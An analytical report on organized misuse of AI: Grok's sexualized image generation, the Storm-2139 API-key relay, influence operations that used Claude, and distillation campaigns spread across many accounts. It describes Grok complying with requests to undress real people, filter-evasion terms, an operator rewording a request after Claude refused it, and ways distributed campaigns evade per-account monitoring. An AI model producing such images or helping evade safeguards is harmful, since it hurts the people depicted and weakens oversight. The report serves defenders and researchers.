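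The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classified 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to about 4.6 million images gave an estimate of 3 million. This is higher than the Times estimate partly because the Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting classification errors. Neither the Center nor the Times could check consent, so both totals may include pictures that people requested of themselves.

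On January 8, X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users. A second restriction, on edits that undress people, followed on January 14, according to The Independent. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced some other revealing outfits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, and Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that the app was still undressing people in photos.

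### A crowd or a trend

Most of the people using Grok in early January were probably not part of an organized crowd. They had few safeguards to defeat, because Grok usually did what they asked. Each public request also showed everyone else the wording and the result, so people could copy one another without joining a forum. The published counts do not measure how much people did this, and the groups that did the counting did not look for organizers elsewhere.

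Better evidence of a committed core comes from a few weeks later. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, after both restrictions. Grok had generated an image in 50,041 of the conversations they could analyze. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person who reviewed them confirmed that in 1,526, a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. That is about 3 percent of the conversations with images, and the rate persisted throughout the period. In 57 of the 1,526, users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

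These cases came from 839 users. The 170 users who appeared more than once accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active users for 20 percent. The true concentration may be higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and some people who appeared once had probably made other requests. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit of 43 incidents that identified substitute terms people used to evade Grok's safeguards. Using such terms is closer to an attack than anything most users had needed to do in the first days of January.

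The distinction affects what X should do, because bans and account linking would be as weak against a trend as they are against forum readers who copy a jailbreak. But X could detect the surge from total volume alone, since Grok was posting 14 times as many images as before, and could restrict the feature for everyone at once.

Bans make more sense against repeat users. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, removing the 170 repeat users would have eliminated more than half of the cases, provided they didn't return with new accounts. The rest came from 669 people with one case each, and only a change to Grok itself would have prevented most of those cases.

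X could also have delivered edited photos privately. This would have deprived users of an audience and of examples to copy, but it would have hidden the abuse from its victims and from anyone trying to measure it.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft has described a much more organized group it calls Storm-2139. The company says it discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was making forbidden images with its customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The *Amended Complaint* (2025) in its lawsuit alleges that the group stole keys from several customers and used them to run a relay to Microsoft's image generator, through which users made thousands of harmful images.

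Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and payment; and users, who made the images. Many of the images were sexual pictures of celebrities.

However, three of the seven users listed in the complaint apparently never made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may have only wanted access that somebody else was paying for. Using a relay is therefore evidence of unauthorized access but not of making abusive images.

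The group's size is unclear. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspects that members sent several such emails to shift the blame.

Stolen keys also undermine the monitoring of individual accounts. Microsoft's system tracks how often and how seriously each customer's requests trigger its filters, and the company usually emails the customer before suspending access. If a thief is using the key, that email goes to the victim, who can then replace the key. But a group with keys from several companies can switch to another. Microsoft would have to compare customers' accounts to see that the same group was behind the abuse.

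### Makers, educators and promoters

Roles can also develop without a business to assign them. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied people who make fake intimate images of real people. It used 282,154 comments from one long-running 4chan community and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, covering June 9 to November 21, 2025.

The researchers read samples from both sites to list roles and actions. Two of them labeled 400 posts from 4chan by hand, and the team used these to train a classifier that labeled the rest. On 200 other posts, the classifier scored 0.85 out of 1 for roles and 0.68 for actions, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false labels. Reddit discussions were too varied for this approach, so the team searched them for the names of 54 commercial "nudify" apps. The team analyzed only text and viewed no images. A post can count toward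 more than one role in the table.

| Role | What people in this role do | Number of posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socializers | Discuss and react to images and tools | More than 220,000 |
| Makers | Share images they have generated | About 81,000 |
| Requesters | Ask for images, tools or instructions | About 10,000 |
| Educators | Share tools and guides, and answer questions | 3,659 |
| Promoters (on Reddit) | Advertise commercial apps | 2,456 with a referral link |

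Educators wrote only 1.3 percent of the 4chan posts, but they may have had an outsized influence. Medeiros and colleagues could follow 391 people who used names, of whom 71 began posting generated images after first appearing in another role. Forty of the 71, or 56 percent, had interacted with an educator before that. This doesn't prove that educators caused the change, because active members have more contact with everyone, and the study does not report how many people interacted with educators and never made an image. More than 95 percent of posts were anonymous, so these 391 people may not be typical.

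The community seems to have been better at teaching people than at making images for them. Only 62 of 17,702 image requests, or 0.4 percent, received a response that the researchers counted as fulfilling the request. The true number is probably higher, because the classifier's most common error was missing a label.

Another 4chan board, Adult Requests, apparently centred more on producers filling other users' requests. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos there over 41 days in early 2026. A small group of active producers sustained the board, and the most prolific made 780 items. About 56 percent of the items showed people who were not celebrities. The community that Medeiros and colleagues studied had moved to this board in November 2025, so the two studies may include some of the same people.

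Promoters on Reddit needed even less contact with each other. Some apps gave users free credits for bringing in customers, and 1,021 people shared referral links. Even the ten most active each posted links on fewer than 15 days. The credits gave many people a reason to promote the apps at the same time without a leader or a shared plan.

### Effects of restrictions, filters, lawsuits and closures

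Restricting a feature produced the fastest visible change. Conger and colleagues report that the number of Grok images fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users, although interest may have been fading too. Whether the proportion of sexual images also fell is unknown. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions. Their 3 percent figure is not comparable with the January estimates because they counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people. The 839 users in their study were presumably paying subscribers, so having payment details on file did not deter them.

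Medeiros and colleagues also describe a nudify app that changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of the app on Reddit fell sharply, which is good evidence that the credits had driven the advertising, but some users switched to other apps, and nobody measured how many images people made. The second company they describe is Civitai, a website for sharing image models, which removed models of real people in May 2025. Mentions of image-making tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, which may mean that sharing moved there, but the data begin in June, so they can't be compared with mentions from before the removal.

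The evidence for filtering prompts is weaker. Microsoft promised better safeguards in October 2023, and less than four months later 4chan users were competing every day to get past its filters. The October changes may still have reduced hateful images, since the later contest was about sexual ones. A filter that checks only the text of a request also misses a lot of abuse. Three quarters of the abusive Grok conversations combined at least two kinds of edit, and some edits look harmless without the photo. Fontana and colleagues recommend judging the conversation, the original photo and the result together before the result appears in public.

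Suing suppliers can disrupt a group that depends on a few people and websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified members of Storm-2139 in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft reports that the seizure disrupted the service and that members began to blame one another. Some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft considers this reaction a sign of deterrence, but it has not published counts of abusive images before and after the seizure or shown whether users found another relay.

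Researchers have measured more carefully what happens when a forum closes, though the closure they studied coincided with a new law. MrDeepFakes, a leading site for fake sexual videos, shut down on May 5, 2025, after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened on three other sites. For each section with fake images, it estimates what would have happened without the two events by combining the same site's other pornographic sections into a mix that had followed a similar trend beforehand.

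| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 |
| Website A, AI and other fakes | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, AI and other fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 (not significant) |
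| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 (not significant) |

These results are strong evidence against a large drop on the other sites, but weaker evidence that people moved to them. MrDeepFakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its lifetime, far fewer than the increase on Website A alone, and activity on Website A had started to rise before the law passed. Image generators were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased AI posts but not posts in the comparison sections. The 4chan result is also less reliable because the site was offline for much of late April. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure.

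Measures by commercial providers also affect only part of this activity. Grok accounted for 13 percent of the mentions of specific models in the 4chan community that Medeiros and colleagues studied, and three quarters of requests for resources were for tools that let people generate images independently. Cui and colleagues attributed more than 40 percent of the images they found to the Stable Diffusion family of open models, and two thirds of the videos to another open model, Wan. In *Abusing Athletes*, Graphika analyst López G. found 4chan users making fake sexual images of Olympic athletes during the 2026 Winter Games with models on their own computers, where no provider's filters or bans apply. Medeiros and colleagues therefore recommend acting against the people who teach newcomers and the services that host models, share files or process payments.

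## Influence operations, before and after language models

An influence operation tries to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind it. Many of these operations have paid staff, managers and a plan, which a 4chan crowd lacks. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg, whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter, Facebook and other platforms before and after the 2016 US election.

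### Account types at the Internet Research Agency

Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, examined how the agency divided its work on Twitter. They began with 3,841 accounts that Twitter had linked to the agency and kept the 1,311 that tweeted mostly in English between June 2015 and December 2017. After reading the tweets, they sorted 1,133 of these accounts into five types. The rest had tweeted too little to classify.

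| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Average per account | Typical content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right troll | 617 | 663,740 | 1,076 | Nativist messages and support for Donald Trump |
| Left troll | 230 | 405,549 | 1,763 | Messages about race and identity, and attacks on Hillary Clinton |
| News feed | 54 | 567,846 | 10,516 | Links to real local news, under names like @TodayPittsburgh |
| Hashtag gamer | 110 | 216,895 | 1,955 | Word games with some political jokes |
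| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | 83 | An invented story about contaminated Thanksgiving turkeys |

These figures come from a working paper. In the journal version, Linvill and Warren (2020) found the same five types over a longer period, from 2009 to 2018.

Accounts rarely changed type, but the agency shifted its effort between types. News feeds tweeted at a steady rate, while trolls posted in bursts. On the evening of October 5, 2016, the hashtag gamers were busy and then stopped. At noon UTC the next day, the trolls started tweeting heavily and continued for at least 14 hours, with most of the tweets coming from left trolls. A second burst followed on the morning of October 7. That evening, WikiLeaks released the first batch of emails stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman. The timing suggests the agency may have known about the release in advance, but Linvill and Warren warn that it is hard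 to infer a strategy without knowing more about the agency's goals.

The tweets show how the agency divided work among accounts but don't show how it divided work among employees. The same employee could have run both a left troll and a right troll. The agency was both an organization and a Sybil attack, because its paid staff posed as a much larger number of unconnected Americans.

Even Twitter's list of accounts contained mistakes. Linvill and Warren removed 18 accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people, and an earlier version of the list had included the accounts of at least four real people with no connection to the agency.

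The agency's work had little measurable effect on voters. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the 2016 Twitter campaign which found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so these results do not show that it failed entirely.

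### Finding accounts that act together

Platforms call this coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which accounts act together while hiding who runs them or their connection to each other. Each account may look like one opinionated person, so a monitor that checks accounts one at a time has little to detect. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to look for the connections between accounts.

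An analyst first chooses a trace, something independent users rarely have in common, such as the same obscure links or posting times. The analyst then records which accounts left which traces, scores every pair of accounts by how much their traces overlap, and discards the weak ties. Accounts that are still connected form a group worth investigating.

Suppose five accounts each share five links in a week. Link 1 is a major news story that all of them shared.

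| Account | Links shared |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| D | 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| E | 1, 7, 11, 12, 13 |

A common score, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of links both accounts shared by the number of different links either shared. Each pair among A, B and C has four links in common out of six, which gives 0.67. D and E have two in common out of eight, or 0.25. The other six pairs have only the news story in common, one link out of nine, or 0.11. If the analyst keeps only scores above 0.5, A, B and C form a triangle, and D and E drop out.

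Sharing the news story isn't evidence of coordination, so the analyst could also leave it out. The scores within the triangle then fall slightly, to 0.60, while the score for D and E falls to 0.14 and those for the other six pairs fall to zero. Similarly, Pacheco and colleagues give popular items less weight in two of their case studies. They also ignore accounts with little activity, and in three studies they keep only the strongest 1 percent or 0.5 percent of ties.

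They applied the method to five sets of Twitter data. Among 2,945 accounts that posted images about the Hong Kong protests, they found 315 in three suspicious groups, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. In another case, six accounts took turns using seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides.

A search for bots would have missed many of these accounts. Pacheco and colleagues had bot-detector scores for three of the five cases, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

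The method detects coordinated accounts but does not show why they are coordinated. A, B and C in the example could be three fake accounts or three volunteers at the same animal shelter. In data from the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest group found on one day was 404 accounts tweeting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president messages about gun deaths on its users' behalf. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect each group before anyone decides it is malicious.

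### Telling campaigns from parliaments

Ordinary communities also coordinate, and politicians do so as part of their work. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested whether a classifier could distinguish ten campaigns that Twitter had linked to states from four ordinary groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of users.

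The classifier used networks built from six kinds of tie between accounts, such as retweeting each other or posting the same text, hashtag or link within a minute. Seven statistics described the network for each kind of tie, including its size and how densely it was connected. The classifier was trained on the previous 60 days of these statistics and then applied to new activity. The table gives its results for networks that combined a week of activity.

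| Test | Campaign activity it caught | Flags that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaigns it had trained on, 5 for every 15 ordinary groups | 98% | 99% |
| New campaigns, 5 for every 15 ordinary groups | 88% | 60% |
| New campaigns, 2 for every 18 ordinary groups | 72% | 28% |

The classifier was excellent at recognizing campaigns in its training data, but new ones were much harder to recognize, partly because tactics differed between campaigns. The Saudi campaign posted identical tweets for most of 2018 and then switched to sharing links and hashtags, while the Turkish one used a steady mix of tactics.

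False alarms would make the classifier impractical on a real platform. The results for new campaigns imply that it wrongly flagged roughly a fifth or more of ordinary activity. With ten campaigns among 1,000 ordinary groups, it would catch seven to nine campaigns and wrongly flag about 200 ordinary groups. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more campaigns, and no threshold can separate a campaign from an ordinary group that behaves the same way.

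Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook an ordinary group for a campaign. On three of them, politicians were reacting to an event: the State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. The researchers could not link the other seven days to any event.

The test used only four ordinary groups, and Twitter had already caught all ten campaigns. Campaigns that Twitter missed may be harder to detect.

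### Influence operations that used Claude

Language models make it easy to write the same message in hundreds of different ways, so searching for matching text is a less reliable way to detect an influence operation. But operators who use a commercial model also leave evidence with the company that runs it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations in which people used Claude. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence against Anthropic's logs, although journalists and researchers had independently investigated some of the people and organizations involved.

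One network had links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, an opposition group in exile. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets run by the MEK's political wing. They used a shared AI agent, whose memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. One person loaded the group's founding doctrine into the memory for others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing content without someone directing each session.

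The network also used the agent to impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy the style, then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. Anthropic found no shared account infrastructure or visible coordination between the operators' accounts. But the same playbook appeared in every workspace, and references to the group's leaders and an approval committee suggested central direction, though Anthropic could not confirm it.

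Whereas people on a forum have to find a prompt, copy it and learn when to use it, one person can write instructions in a shared agent's memory file and everyone else who uses the agent gets them automatically. Anthropic observes that people producing content through such systems did not need to coordinate with or even know each other.

In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A program prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image-generator prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about a hundred batches. That averages three or four batches per account, so monitoring each account separately would have revealed much less of the operation. The batches' shared format would be good evidence for linking the accounts, but Anthropic has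 not explained how it connected them.

Anthropic removed one Claude account used in an influence operation aimed at Malaysia, which it linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The company was selling a platform that managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. The platform combined census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, ran a fake news site, and let its operators set how many artificial views each target received. Claude refused some requests, including one involving a document it identified as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording to continue the work.

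In a much simpler Kenyan operation, one person used Claude to write batches of exactly 50 tweets, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. The tweets praised the energy minister and predicted that the opposition would break up. Anthropic found the operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone returning to misuse OpenAI's service.

### How far the operations reached

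Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American research organization. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform. The categories rise as content spreads to other platforms, communities and the news media. The table gives Anthropic's ratings for eight of the nine operations. Anthropic did not rate the ninth, in which people working with Russian state media used Claude as a news desk.

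| Operation | What Anthropic found | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kenyan politics | One person producing batches of 50 tweets | One |
| Malaysian politics | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Two |
| MEK-linked network | A shared AI agent and the group's own media outlets | Two |
| French advertising company | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 X accounts | Two |
| Bangladeshi politics | One person with 29 Claude accounts | Three |
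| Iranian state institutions | Three accounts planning and writing propaganda | Three |
| Campaign linked to United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | A daily operation run through a local radio station | Four |

The categories describe where content spread, not how many people saw or believed it. The Bangladeshi operation reached Category Three because matching videos appeared on three platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that posted them. The MEK-linked network used television and satellite radio but got a lower rating because the group owned those outlets. Its rating also reflects little of the harm to the activist the network impersonated, or to the people inside Iran whom it profiled by details such as arrest history.

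Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media, which already had audiences, and the one Category Four operation relied on an FM station. This supports what OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024), that AI can increase the volume of content but an operation still has to get it in front of people credibly.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

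A recent exception shows how much an operation can achieve when it has other ways of reaching people. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI calls Dark Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. The campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of it seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

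Dark Clark's success was apparently not due to mass-produced AI text. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. They also ran a fake research center through an invented person. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center recruited local researchers, who seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that Russians ran it. Much of what it published was their original research. A group can therefore include people who help an attack without knowing about it.

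### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argue that past failures are a poor guide to what AI will make possible. They warn of malicious swarms, which they define as sets of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms. The Internet Research Agency had to pay people to write and schedule its posts, whereas a swarm could run thousands of personas around the clock and test many versions of a message to see which spread best.

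Such a swarm would also be harder to detect. Similarity networks depend on accounts being more alike than chance would explain, but agents could vary their wording, schedules and personalities. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. They still recommend continuous monitoring for coordination, to make attacks more expensive rather than to prevent all of them.

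None of Anthropic's nine cases clearly fits the whole definition. The MEK-linked network had persistent memory and live conversations, but people reviewed its work. The Bangladeshi program needed little supervision, but it produced fixed batches and, as far as Anthropic reports, did not adapt them to the audience. The Malaysian platform tracked views and likes for its customers, but this falls well short of having agents that improve their own messages.

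Schroeder and colleagues disagree with the company investigators less than it may seem, because they present the harms as conditional, while the companies describe what they have caught so far. Much depends on whether AI will make it easier to gain an audience as well as to write content. Agents that spend months taking part in a community might win followers that a new account could not. The reported cases provide little evidence of this, but several ended before the operators had time to build an audience.

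Reported cases are also a biased sample. AI companies catch operations that use their models and leave recognizable evidence, so the most careful operators may be missing. Some operations may not need human readers. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copied articles across hundreds of sites that few people visited. They think its main audience was the web crawlers that collect training data for language models. If so, a low Breakout rating would not reflect its intended effect.

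### What AI companies and social platforms can see

An AI company can see an operation before it publishes anything. The company's logs may include plans, target lists and instructions to hide who is responsible, which are evidence of intent that a similarity network can't provide. Such a network might link two members of Congress who post the same hashtag in the same minute, just as it would link two fake accounts. A request for 50 tweets that look spontaneous suggests deception, but even this evidence can be ambiguous, since the Kenyan operator used the same method to advertise shops.

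One account at an AI company can also reveal a large operation elsewhere. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a single ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about a campaign against government critics. The campaign involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Operators in the Dark Clark case made the same mistake of using ChatGPT for internal reports. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that their updates to their bosses helped connect Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. Such updates are better evidence of who did the work than of how well it went, because staff have a reason to exaggerate their success.

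Anthropic cannot observe an operation after its content is published, but a social network can see when accounts joined, whom they follow, when they post and whether anyone outside the group responds. In the French case, the fake news sites published nearly identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and most of the accounts promoting the sites were created in the same two months. X, unlike Anthropic, could check the millions of views that the Malaysian platform recorded on its own dashboards.

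Some activity is invisible to both kinds of company. The Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, and that the wider effort used AI models running on the operators' own computers. A social platform could still detect the resulting posts, but it would have no record of the planning.

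## Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some AI developers want a rival model's outputs for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese companies of covertly using outputs this way through thousands of accounts.

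Such a campaign is a Sybil attack, because the accounts are made to look like they belong to unconnected customers. The labor is usually divided too, with resellers obtaining the accounts and an AI company using the answers.

### Why distillation takes so many requests

A jailbreaker who wants one set of instructions can stop after a single good answer, but a student model may need thousands of examples to learn a skill. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, measured this with a 360-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards, that at first solved 3.5 percent of the problems in a grade-school math test. Training on 1,000 math questions with answers raised its score by 7.5 percentage points. With 3,000 questions the gain was 10.4 points, and with 10,000 it was 15.9, roughly double the gain from 1,000.

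A second, somewhat larger student gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900. Khilar concludes that this student could already do the math and only had to learn the expected answer format. The number of requests a distiller needs therefore depends on what the student can already do.

Some projects are small. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

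A company that wants to improve a general-purpose model in many areas needs far more exchanges with the model it copies than one that wants to improve a single skill. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), distillers either train directly on the copied model's answers or have that model generate tens of thousands of different tasks for their own model to practice by trial and error. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One account sending a thousand requests a day would have needed about 44 years to make that many. The companies used about 24,000 accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each.

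### Resellers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so people there who want it often use resellers. These businesses are relays, like the ones that sell jailbroken chatbots, but many of their customers may only want a model they cannot buy directly. The resellers open accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from real companies.

A reseller can spread one customer's requests over many accounts and replace any account the provider bans. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. One of these accounts could contain a student's essay, a programmer's bug and a few of the distiller's questions.

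Resale makes it harder to work out who is copying a model. Account linking may show that a thousand accounts belong to one reseller without showing which of the reseller's customers is doing the copying. In its September report, Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another relay account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Closing a reseller's accounts can therefore disrupt several kinds of misuse, but it also cuts off customers whose only violation was getting around a regional restriction.

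Resellers can supply training data as well as access. Some save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell the transcripts to AI companies. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from such vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need to collect them from Claude itself, so monitoring for the company's own accounts would find nothing. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the service is meant to collect conversations for training.

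### The campaigns that Anthropic and Google reported

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic connected the accounts mainly through technical records, such as network addresses and the data attached to each request. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Some of Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as a single operation.

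The content of the requests also provided evidence, but only when many were viewed together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. An ordinary customer might write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

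Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. A company that controls all the requests can change what its accounts do in a day, whereas jailbreak prompts took weeks to move between forums in 2023.

In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. The table gives the five for which it published totals.

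| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not reported |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
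| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. Anthropic may have become better at finding distillation, and the totals cover different periods, so distillation itself may not have grown twelvefold. Anthropic also counts everything it attributes to a company, including work such as developing training software, so not every exchange became an example for a student model.

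Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per account. It had two main pools of accounts. After Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic does not report that the ban reduced the number of requests for long.

Moonshot's operation was much less conspicuous. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six requests per account per day. The customers thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model, but received Claude's answers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and used them for training. Like the local researchers recruited by the Dark Clark campaign, the customers were unwitting participants. One customer, an engineer working for a Chinese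 state-owned company, unknowingly exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic.

Stronger safeguards on one model can also lead a campaign to target other models. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's skills in computer security but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards interfered. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because, Anthropic observed, they considered the safeguards on those models weaker.

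As with the influence operations, these figures and attributions rest mainly on Anthropic's own logs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has argued that distillation strengthens the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips. Both are reasons to be cautious about its account of how much the campaigns mattered, but weaker reasons to doubt that they happened, since Google and the US government have reported similar activity.

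Google's main example, described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is a much smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy the reasoning ability of its Gemini models in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign while it was under way and took steps to protect the model's reasoning. It has not published the number of accounts, so the case is evidence of large-scale copying but not necessarily of copying through many accounts. Google also attributes such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, not only in China.

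### The US accusations and the replies

In a memo, the White House accused foreign organizations, most of them in China, of industrial-scale distillation through proxy accounts (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

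Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made more detailed allegations on September 8 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. They also judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

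The agencies describe campaigns that run through several channels at once. A company may buy access directly or through a cloud provider, a reseller, or a service that offers many developers' models and removes information about the user. Teams also share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If a provider blocks one channel, software switches the requests to another. No single provider can see a whole campaign, so the agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and legitimate resellers compare records.

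They also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one person would generate. These signs might have revealed Alibaba's accounts, which made hundreds of requests a day, but probably not Moonshot's, which made about six. Third, they recommend altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. If the suspicion is wrong, a legitimate customer gets a worse answer, perhaps without being able to tell.

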